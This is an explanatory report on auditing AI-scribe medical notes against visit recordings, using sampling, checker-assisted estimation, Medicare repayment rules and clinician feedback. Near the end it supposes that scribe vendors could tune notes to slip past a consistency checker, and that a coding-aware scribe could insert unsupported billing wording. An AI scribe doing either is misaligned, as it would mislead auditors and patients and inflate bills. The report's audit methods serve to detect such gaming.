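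Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found the same effect when they estimated a language model's accuracy on an 8,000-question test. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits with 200 human checks. The typical error was 4.56 points when they checked equal numbers from each group and 2.46 when they checked in proportion to group size. The stated confidence didn't have to be accurate, because they used it only to form the groups.

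A risk-targeted sample consists of notes that someone has reason to suspect, such as those a checker flagged or those with wording that recurs across patients. This is the quickest way to find false statements. On its own, it doesn't give a rate for the clinic, because nobody has looked at the notes that seemed fine. Finding that 60% of the suspicious notes are unsupported still leaves the rate for all notes unknown.

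### A two-phase estimate

An auditor can use a checker's flags and still get an unbiased rate by listening to the recordings for random samples of both flagged and unflagged notes. The checker first processes every note in the frame. If it flags 300 of 2,000 notes, people then listen to the recordings for a random sample of those 300 and another of the remaining 1,700.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
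| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes in the frame | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Recordings that people heard | 100 | 170 | 270 |
| Unsupported among those | 60 (60%) | 5 (2.9%) | 65 |
| Estimated unsupported notes in the frame | 180 | 50 | 230 |

The estimate is 230 / 2,000 = 11.5%. Written with weights, it is

0.15 × 60/100 + 0.85 × 5/170 = 0.09 + 0.025 = 0.115

The raw flag rate of 15% is too high because 40% of the flags were wrong. Dividing the 65 unsupported notes by the 270 recordings gives 24%, which is even less accurate because the auditor deliberately and heavily oversampled flagged notes.

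The standard error combines the uncertainty from both groups:

√[0.15² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.85² × 0.029 × 0.971 / 170] = 0.0132

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.9% to 14.1% before allowing for clustering. A design effect of 1.9 would widen it to between 7.9% and 15.1%.

If the auditor hadn't listened to the 170 recordings for unflagged notes, she would know only that about 180 flagged notes were unsupported, or 9% of the frame. Any number of the other 1,700 notes could be unsupported, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Choi and colleagues derive limits of this kind for any audit in which some cases remain unchecked. The checker missed about 50 of the 230 unsupported notes here, so she can't narrow the range by assuming that it catches them all. A second checker can't replace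 listening to the recordings, since the two may miss the same errors.

The unflagged notes also account for about 70% of the variance in the estimate. The 5 cases among 170 are compatible with a rate of about 1% to 7%, and each percentage point represents 17 notes. The best way to divide the sample is Neyman allocation, which makes each group's sample proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. Here that gives 91 flagged and 179 unflagged notes, close to what the auditor used. She wouldn't know the rates beforehand, so she would have to guess them or take them from a pilot.

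| How the auditor chooses 270 notes | 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | 3.8 points |
| Two-phase, in proportion to group size (about 40 flagged, 230 unflagged) | 2.9 points |
| Two-phase, 100 flagged and 170 unflagged | 2.6 points |
| Flagged notes only | No rate |

A simple random sample would need about 580 notes for a margin of 2.6 points, so using the checker cuts the listening by more than half.

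An alternative is to correct the flag rate with the checker's known error rates, the approach taken in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If the checker flags a share s of unsupported notes and a share a of supported ones, then

unsupported rate = (flag rate − a) / (s − a)

In the worked example, s is 180 / 230 = 78.3% and a is 120 / 1,770 = 6.8%, which again gives 11.5%. The estimate can be wrong if a clinic takes s and a from the vendor instead of listening to recordings. If the true value of a were 10% in this clinic's notes, the same 15% flag rate would mean an unsupported rate of only 7.3%.

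Measuring s and a locally takes a lot of listening. Choi and colleagues compared this method with a simple random audit for 56 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair judging the other's answers. The method required fewer human labels for only 6 pairs. By their formula, using it with the checker in the worked example would require about 40% more human reviews than a simple random sample, while the two-phase estimate requires fewer than half as many. The method requires more reviews mainly because dividing by s − a magnifies every error in the two measured rates.

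### Reporting undecided cases

Some recordings won't show whether a documented service took place. Suppose reviewers check 200 services and find 150 supported, 20 unsupported and 30 undecided. If all 30 undecided services took place, the unsupported rate is 20 / 200 = 10%. If none did, it is 50 / 200 = 25%. The audit should report the range of 10% to 25% because the recordings can't narrow it.

Leaving out the undecided services gives a rate of 20 / 170 = 11.8%. This rate is correct only if the undecided services are as likely to be false as the others, which is doubtful when they are undecided because the recording was paused or a questionnaire was on paper. The auditor can still publish this rate next to the range if she states the assumption.

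The range from 10% to 25% describes the 200 services in the sample. It is not a confidence interval, and a larger sample would not narrow it. To allow for sampling error as well, she can take the lower confidence limit of the 10% and the upper limit of the 25%, which gives roughly 6% to 31%.

Existing audits often choose one end of the range by rule. Charles River Associates notes that providers reporting their own potential fraud must treat missing items as errors, because federal programmes require them to keep records that support their claims. Oregon Health Authority likewise counts a missing chart against the organisation in its childbirth measures. Such rules stop providers from benefiting when they lose evidence, but they would be unfair in an audit against recordings, since a clinician has no duty to read a paper questionnaire aloud. HHS OIG is more cautious about claims that nobody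 can resolve, such as those whose records a flood destroyed, because treating them as correct may hide fraud and assuming that they resemble the rest may be wrong.

The best way to narrow the range is to look for other evidence on the 30 cases, such as saved questionnaires. The auditor can also exclude from the sampling frame services that audio can rarely confirm or rule out, provided she decides this before drawing the sample and reports the exclusion.

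### Comparing notes before and after a scribe

A clinic that wants to know whether its scribe made notes more or less accurate needs to compare two rates, which requires a larger sample than estimating one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10%, it needs about 683 notes from each period, before any allowance for clustering. A fall from 20% to 10% requires only 197 from each.

Even with enough notes, something else may have changed when the scribe was introduced, such as a template or a billing rule. The clinic can allow for this by also tracking clinicians who didn't adopt the scribe. Mass General Brigham used such a comparison for documentation time, with more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. Suppose the unsupported rate in an audit falls from 18% to 12% among adopters and from 17% to 15% among the others. The scribe's estimated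 effect is then a fall of 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the adopters would have followed the same trend as the others without the scribe. It also requires recordings of visits whose notes clinicians wrote without a draft.

The visits have to be comparable too. If clinicians recorded a random share of visits during the baseline but afterwards recorded only the visits they chose, the rate could fall because the later recorded visits were simpler.

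A scribe can also change how many notes document the service. In this invented example, the two ways of counting give opposite results.

| Per 1,000 visits | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes that document smoking advice | 200 | 400 |
| Unsupported | 30 | 40 |
| Unsupported share of documented services | 15% | 10% |
| Unsupported statements per 1,000 visits | 30 | 40 |

A documented statement has become more reliable, but patients' records contain more false statements than before. The clinic should report both figures.

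If a checker helps with the comparison, each period needs its own human correction. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that pooling the correction across groups can bias the estimates when a model's errors differ between them. Suppose the true rate falls from 12% to 10%. The checker flags 12% of the old notes, which is correct, and 15% of the new ones, perhaps because it handles the scribe's style badly. Separate corrections of 0 and −5 points recover the true rates. With equal samples from the two periods, the pooled correction is −2.5 points, which gives 9.5% before and 12.5% after, an apparent rise of 3 points when the rate actually fell by 2.

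Listening to more notes would make the two corrections more precise, but it wouldn't remove this bias, which comes from the difference between them. Mozer also warns that companies often update language models without notice. So the clinic should run the same version of the checker on both periods' transcripts, if it still has them.

### Rates for individual clinicians

A sample large enough to estimate a clinic's rate is usually too small to estimate any one clinician's. If 3 of a clinician's 10 sampled notes are unsupported, her estimated rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If all 40 clinicians in a clinic had a true rate of 10%, each would have a 7% chance of at least 3 unsupported notes in 10, so about three of them would have an estimated rate of 30% or more by chance.

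The number of notes required depends on how much clinicians really differ. Reliability is the share of the variation in clinicians' measured rates that reflects real differences between them:

reliability = m × ρ / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If the correlation between notes by the same clinician is 0.1, ten notes per clinician give a reliability of 0.53, so nearly half of the variation in clinicians' measured rates is noise. A reliability of 0.8 requires 36 notes per clinician, and 0.9 requires 81. Estimating a rate of 15% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 49 notes.

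About 50 randomly chosen notes is a reasonable minimum for drawing conclusions about a clinician's rate. With 50 notes, a clinician whose true rate is 10% has less than a one in 10,000 chance of showing 30% or more. One clear contradiction on a recording is still enough to show that a particular note is wrong.

Few clinicians will document one service 50 times within a 30-day deletion window, so the auditor may have to collect notes over several months. Until then, she can combine the clinician's own rate with the clinic's average, weighting the clinician's rate by its reliability. For a clinician with 3 unsupported notes in 10, in a clinic with an average of 12%, that gives

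0.53 × 30% + 0.47 × 12% = 21.5%

This estimate will usually be closer to the truth than 30%, but it is unfair to a clinician who really is unusual, because it pulls both good and bad records towards the average.

### Prediction-powered inference

The two-phase estimate is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining many machine predictions with a small number of human labels. Its basic formula is

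estimate = average prediction for all notes + average of (human verdict − prediction) for the notes that people heard

An unsupported verdict counts as 1 and a supported one as 0, and likewise for flagged and unflagged notes. Suppose people listen to a simple random sample of 200 of the 2,000 notes. Of the 30 flagged notes in it, 18 are unsupported and 12 are false alarms. Of the 170 unflagged notes, 5 are unsupported. The checker was too high on 12 notes and too low on 5, so the estimate is

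15% + (5 − 12) / 200 = 15% − 3.5% = 11.5%

The correction removes the checker's bias even when the checker is poor, because people measured the error on randomly chosen notes. A poor checker still makes the estimate less precise. PPI++, a refinement, therefore multiplies the predictions by a factor λ, which is near 1 for an accurate checker and near 0 for a useless one. With yes-or-no flags, the best λ is the difference between the unsupported rates of flagged and unflagged notes, here 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57. The result is then the same as weighting the two groups separately.

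| Estimate from the same 200 reviews | Rate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human verdicts alone | 11.5% | 4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 11.5% | 4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.57 | 11.5% | 3.4 points |

The general method can also directly use a checker's estimated probability that each note is unsupported, which gives more information than a yes-or-no flag. Mozer explains that the method also covers quantities other than averages, such as regression coefficients, which an auditor could use to study whether longer visits have fewer unsupported statements. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to audits that select notes in several waves.

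Mozer shows that the basic formula for prediction-powered inference is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that PPI++ matches their generalised regression estimator. An auditor can therefore use the survey literature's established rules for allocating reviews and checking the results.

The standard formulas assume that nobody used the human-reviewed notes to build the checker. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) examines what happens when the training data overlap with the notes used for the correction. A correction estimated from notes the checker was tuned on will tend to be too small, so the auditor should finalize the checker's instructions and threshold before drawing the notes for human review.

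## Acting on the findings, and how clinicians and vendors adapt

An estimated rate tells a clinic how large its problem is, but someone still has to deal with each false entry that reviewers confirm. Suppose a signed note has "PHQ-9 completed today, negative", while on the recording the clinician tells the patient that they will leave the questionnaire for next time. Once a person has listened and confirmed the contradiction, the clinic has five things to do:

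1. Tell the clinician and hear her account.
2. Amend the record.
3. Find out whether the patient still needs the service.
4. Correct the quality score.
5. Review any claim that the entry supported.

If a delay could harm the patient, the third step should come first.

### The clinician, the record and the patient

The reviewer should show the clinician the sentence, play her the passage and ask how the sentence got into the note. She may know about something that wasn't recorded. If the patient filled in the form at the front desk after the visit, the clinic should have a saved copy, which would change the verdict. If the only evidence is the clinician's memory, the verdict stays, but the audit file should include her account.

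The clinician then adds a dated correction, such as "PHQ-9 not completed at this visit", and leaves the original sentence readable. Overwriting that sentence would hide the mistake from colleagues who have already relied on it. The clinic should also search the patient's later notes, because copied text may have carried the false result forward. Patients can start this process too. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* notes that HIPAA gives them a right to amend the information in their record set.

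A false "negative" screening result in the chart can stop anyone from screening the patient again, so the clinic should check whether she has been screened since and, if not, offer a screening. Smoking advice that was missed can usually wait until her next visit. The audit identifies only the patients whose recordings reviewers heard. If the false sentence came from a template, the clinic can search its notes for the same wording and offer the service to every patient it finds, although some won't need it.

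### Recalculating the quality score

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 eligible smokers and 900 of them have counselling on record, so it reports 90%. If 11.5% of those entries are unsupported, as in the two-phase estimate, then

900 × (1 − 0.115) / 1,000 = 79.7%

The confidence interval for the 11.5% ran from 8.9% to 14.1%, which puts the corrected score between 77% and 82%.

This calculation assumes that none of the 100 patients without an entry received counselling. If some did, the clinic gave more care than 79.7% suggests:

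| Patients without an entry who received counselling | Share of all 1,000 who received it |
| --- | --- |
| None | 79.7% |
| 30 | 82.7% |
| All 100 | 89.7% |

Even the figure in the last row is just below the reported 90%. Undocumented care does not count toward the quality measure, so the corrected score remains about 80% unless clinicians can truthfully add the missing entries.

The figure could also be too low. Some services marked "no support found" did take place, and another clinician's counselling may have met the measure for a patient whose visit note is wrong. If the auditor sampled only recorded visits, applying her rate to all 900 entries assumes that the same rate applies to unrecorded visits.

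A clinic can't submit the estimate of 80%, because it submits codes for individual patients. If reviewers have confirmed 30 of the roughly 104 false entries, the clinic can correct those 30, which gives 870 of 1,000, or 87%. It should report the estimate alongside that figure to whoever relies on the score. Adding a less favourable code may not correct even those 30, because CMS uses the most advantageous code when a clinic submits this measure more than once. The clinic should ask CMS how to withdraw the original.

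### Repaying Medicare

Many unsupported entries have no effect on payment. Brief smoking advice may earn quality credit without a separate charge, and the visit may qualify for its billing level without that advice. But if the clinic billed 99406 for 90 seconds of counselling, it received money for a service shorter than the code's minimum time.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* (2023) defines a Medicare overpayment as any funds that a provider has received or kept without being entitled to them, so an honest mistake can create one. The duty to repay starts when the provider "identifies" the overpayment. Until CMS's new definition of that word took effect on 1 January 2025, it included overpayments that the provider should have discovered through reasonable diligence. Holland & Knight's *Final Medicare Overpayment Rules a Mixed Bag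 for Providers* (2024) describes the change as a response to litigation over whether the old test punished mere negligence.

Under the current text of eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*, a provider has identified an overpayment when it *knowingly* receives or keeps one. The rule uses the definition of "knowingly" from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against fraudulent billing. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *False claims*, covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and doesn't require the government to prove an intent to defraud. A clinic that files away an audit report without reading it could therefore be worse off than one that never suspected a problem.

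Suppose a clinic learns on 1 March that it was overpaid for one 99406 claim.

| Date | What the law provides |
| --- | --- |
| 31 March | Last day to give the government everything the clinic knows and qualify for reduced damages, if the claim was knowingly false |
| 30 April | Ordinary deadline for reporting and repaying, 60 days after identification |
| 28 August | Latest end of a suspension of that deadline, if the clinic is investigating related overpayments in good faith |

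The suspension ends sooner if the clinic finishes calculating the total. Money it keeps past the deadline becomes an "obligation" under the False Claims Act, and knowingly avoiding an obligation carries a civil penalty plus three times the government's damages. If the clinic disclosed within 30 days, cooperated fully and wasn't already facing a case or aware of an investigation, a court may reduce the multiple to two.

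The penalty can far exceed the sum in dispute. At a hypothetical $15 each, 100 false claims would cost Medicare $1,500, or $4,500 when tripled. The statute's basic penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation, would add at least $500,000 if a court applied it to every claim.

Medicare's overpayment rule covers the past six years and lets a provider estimate what it owes from a sample if it describes the method. An auditor should be careful with old claims, because the recordings will usually be gone and this year's unsupported rate applies only to the notes she sampled from. If a template introduced three years ago caused the problem, the clinic can search older notes for its wording, but it will need other evidence of whether those services took place.

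### Error, template, scribe or fraud

CMS estimates that 7.3% of traditional Medicare payments in 2026, or $34.0 billion, were improper, according to *Medicare Program Integrity*, a brief from the health policy organisation KFF. The brief stresses that this is not an estimate of fraud, which requires knowingly submitting false information. Likewise, an auditor who finds an unsupported service in a note has to look at several findings together before drawing conclusions about the cause.

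| Likely cause | Where the sentence first appears | How the findings spread | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated error | In the draft or in an edit | One or two notes with different wording and no link to payment | Correct the note and check a few more |
| Template fault | Between draft and signature | The same wording in notes by everyone who uses the template | Remove the default text and see if the sentence disappears from new notes |
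| Scribe fault | In the draft | Similar mistakes across clinicians, perhaps starting with a software update | Send examples to the vendor and retest after its fix |
| Suspected fraud | Usually between draft and signature | Contradicted entries by a few people, concentrated where they raise payment, continuing after a warning | Preserve the evidence and ask a lawyer before any further interviews |

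Some warning signs can have more than one cause. UTHealth Houston's red flags include identical language across visits and a rise in high-level billing codes, and it also suggests checking whether clinicians sign notes without changing them. Unedited notes suggest that the clinician reviewed the scribe's drafts poorly, not that the clinician invented anything.

Suppose a clinician documents exactly four minutes of smoking counselling in 25 of 30 audited notes, while 22 of the recordings have less than three. Code 99406 requires more than three minutes, so this could be deliberate inflation, but a template that defaults to "4 minutes" could also produce it. The template is the better explanation if her colleagues' notes have the same sentence, but it is much less likely if she enters four minutes only for patients whose insurer pays for the code. Even then, the auditor has only evidence of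 a motive, and investigators would have to establish what the clinician knew.

### Feedback from recordings that patients made

Most clinics will want the audit to prevent false entries as well as correct them. The closest evidence comes from a programme by Saul Weiner, the physician who led the study of 105 notes and hidden recordings, and his colleagues at the VA. They used recordings to check whether clinicians paid attention to patients' circumstances. For example, a patient's diabetes may be out of control because she can't afford her insulin. If nobody asks, the chart will show an increase in the dose that looks reasonable.

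*Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) describes a program in clinics at six VA medical centres. Waiting-room staff offered patients an encrypted recorder, which most could carry openly or conceal. Trained coders listened for signs that a patient was struggling, then noted whether the clinician asked about them, what circumstances emerged and whether the care plan addressed those circumstances. At monthly meetings, a respected colleague presented anonymous examples of good and bad practice. Clinicians also received a weekly case by email and could ask for examples from their own clinics.

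The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which sites begin an intervention at different times and those still waiting serve as a comparison. The researchers randomised the order for four sites, but the other two had already taken part in the programme. Between May 2017 and May 2019, patients recorded 4,496 visits with 666 clinicians.

| Result | Without the comparison condition | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
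| Relevant circumstances that clinicians addressed, before and after feedback | 413 of 618 (67%) | 1,707 of 2,367 (72%) |
| Problems that improved within 4 to 6 months, by whether the plan addressed the circumstances | 218 of 474 (46%) | 901 of 1,227 (73%) |

The coders who checked the later outcomes didn't know how their colleagues had rated the care plan. That makes the second row more convincing, although patients whose circumstances are easy to address may also be the most likely to improve.

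Weiner and colleagues also estimated that the programme avoided 987 hospital admissions and saved $25.2 million, at a cost of $337,242. This result is the least certain because it is based on all the participating clinicians' patients, few of whom made a recording, and because emergency department visits didn't fall. The researchers accept that other factors may have contributed.

The programme is good evidence that feedback from recordings can modestly change what clinicians do. It didn't measure whether notes became more truthful, and no trial appears to have tested feedback on unsupported entries.

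### Better care or better measurement

Clinicians who know that someone may check their recordings can respond in ways that help patients, or in ways that only help the score.

Some clinicians already narrate their examinations aloud so that the scribe will include them. This raises the share of examinations that the recording captures, and patients may like to know what the clinician is doing. But narration doesn't mean that more examinations take place, and a clinician can say "lungs clear" without having listened to them. If narrated lung examinations rise from 30 to 80 per 100 visits while an observer counts 85 examinations throughout, the increase comes entirely from better measurement.

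**Reading a brief script to the microphone.** No study in the audit literature described here has measured this, so it remains conjecture. A script could improve care if clinicians had previously forgotten to advise smokers to quit, since even brief advice helps some of them do so. It does little if the clinician recites one sentence while typing. An auditor could check whether the wording is identical across patients and whether each patient had a chance to answer. Better still, the clinic could follow up with smokers and count how many started treatment or tried to quit, as the VA researchers did when they checked outcomes months later.

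If clinicians stopped recording visits in which they expected to skip a service, the unsupported rate would fall, but care would stay the same or get worse. Stanford's emergency physicians used their scribe more for some kinds of patients than others, though there is no evidence that an audit caused this. The clinic should track the share of eligible visits with a recording. If that share drops from 60% to 40% just as the audit begins, a lower unsupported rate is weak evidence of better care. Randomly choosing which consenting patients' visits to record would make selective recording harder.

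Clinicians may also try harder when recorded. Some VA patients thought their doctor was more thorough, and one clinician told researchers that her visits probably ran longer because she felt they had to be ideal. Carrying the recorder openly rather than hiding it made no detectable difference to how often clinicians asked about problems (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.11). That is reassuring, but everyone in these clinics knew about the programme, so the comparison can't show how the same clinicians behaved when nobody could be recording.

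Vendors have their own reasons to adapt. Ambience Healthcare's *Ambience’s compliance-first approach to documentation* advertises a "coding-aware" scribe that suggests billing codes and supports them with matching text in the note. This may help clinicians record work they did, but it could also add wording that a code requires when nothing in the visit supports it. Marketing material can't show which happens more often. Abridge told KFF Health News that it monitors clinicians' edits and star ratings after releasing a model (republished by HealthDay, 2026). Edits and ratings are useful signals of what clinicians like, but a clinician who overlooks a false sentence won't correct it or lower the rating because of it.

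A vendor might also tune its notes to pass a particular consistency checker. It could do this honestly, by making statements more accurate, or by finding phrases that the checker rarely flags. There is no documented case of the latter. Reviewers can tell the difference by continuing to listen to a random sample of recordings. If the checker flags 10% of services in January and 4% in June, but reviewers find 12% unsupported in both months, the notes pass the checker more often but are no more accurate.

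### The surveillance objection

Clinicians have good reasons to dislike an audit of their conversations. A recording captures jokes, hesitation and blunt advice that depend on years of acquaintance, and a stranger may judge them without that context. Patients may also say less, because a reviewer hears what they tell the clinician in confidence. Unlike the clinician, they gain nothing directly from a check on the clinic's quality score. If the audit leads a patient to stop mentioning her drinking, it has made her care worse, even if everything in her note is true.

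Ball, Weiner and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of a patient-collected audio recording audit & feedback quality improvement program*, asked people in the VA programme about these fears. They held 12 focus groups with clinical staff, interviewed 30 leaders and collected 214 surveys from clinicians and 800 from patients. One clinician wondered "how honest could I be in a conversation" with patients they knew well. A leader reported that nurses feared the recordings could lead to discipline. Among the patients, 91% felt comfortable recording their doctor, but a few felt they were spying, and one had been nervous about discussing sex.

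The programme responded mainly by ruling out punishment. Coders removed identifying details before anyone else saw the results, and clinicians saw their own data only if they asked for it. In the focus groups, many clinicians said their early worries faded once they had seen how colleagues used the recordings. In the surveys, however, the share of clinicians who felt comfortable was above 62% each year but didn't measurably rise. The 91% figure comes only from patients who volunteered, so it doesn't show how people who refused the recorder would have felt.

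An audit of documented services can borrow much of this design. Managers can receive results for the whole clinic, without breakdowns for groups so small that individuals could be identified. Each clinician can see her own findings, listen to the recorded passages and challenge the verdicts. Small samples provide little information about individual clinicians, so the clinic loses almost nothing by withholding rankings.

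But the clinic can't extend the VA's promise of anonymity to every finding. The VA's coders looked for missed opportunities, which nobody had to correct. A false PHQ-9 result must be removed from a particular patient's record, and a false claim may require repayment. The clinic should therefore tell clinicians in advance that a named person will know who wrote each note, and that three matters can be taken outside the feedback process: a risk to a patient, money owed and evidence of deliberate falsification. Clinicians would accept a promise of complete immunity more readily, but breaking it once would probably destroy their trust in the audit.

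Clinicians may also distrust what management does next. Paul Boyer, a Kaiser Permanente psychotherapist quoted by HealthDay, worries that managers will schedule more patients because they expect a scribe to save time. *Always On*, from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, warns that plaintiffs' lawyers already make good use of data in electronic records and that ambient recordings could cause doctors more trouble. In *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, Brady (2026) reports no public malpractice case tied to a scribe so far, though a physician-lawyer he interviewed cautions that some may exist out of view. A written limit on who may use the recordings, and for what, addresses the worry about managers but can't bind a court.

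### Insurers and regulators

No US insurer or regulator appears to have publicly demanded scribe recordings or transcripts to audit a clinic's notes. The nearest known case is the patient's request in *Raphael v. Mantei*, which did not concern billing. But a private request under an insurer's contract might never become public.

Insurers have so far looked for changes in claims. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* describes two analyses from March 2026. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association linked about $22 million of extra spending to a rise in diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth, many of them in patients who never received a transfusion or other suitable treatment. Trilliant Health, a market research company, found that six large health systems with scribes had shifted towards billing outpatient visits at higher levels. Neither analysis shows whether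 scribes caused the change. Auditors also can't tell from claims alone whether a scribe recorded work that previously went undocumented or added work nobody did, but they could by comparing the documentation with recordings.

Optum, which advises health plans, tells them to watch for coding that providers have manipulated to avoid denials. According to *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, a post on the trade blog HCC Buddy, some payers have begun "downcoding", or paying for a lower level of visit than the clinic billed. The same post quotes researchers who propose that health-care organisations randomly audit signed notes against audio, but it doesn't describe an insurer doing so.

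At least one vendor expects recordings to be used in payment disputes. OrbDoc's *Sleep Soundly During Audit Season* offers clinics a package of timestamped audio clips to send to an insurer that questions a bill. Clips that a clinic picks to defend itself are a poor substitute for an audit because, even if they show that somebody gave the advice in question, they can't show what is missing from other visits.

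*AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, leaves open how federal agencies and insurers should oversee these tools. It also notes that some tools keep no recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks of their accuracy. Routine demands for recordings from insurers could limit these checks further, because a clinic that expects every recording to be used as evidence against its bills has a reason to delete recordings sooner. A regulator could reduce this incentive by asking for an audit's method, sample and results, and requesting recordings only when it has specific grounds for suspicion.
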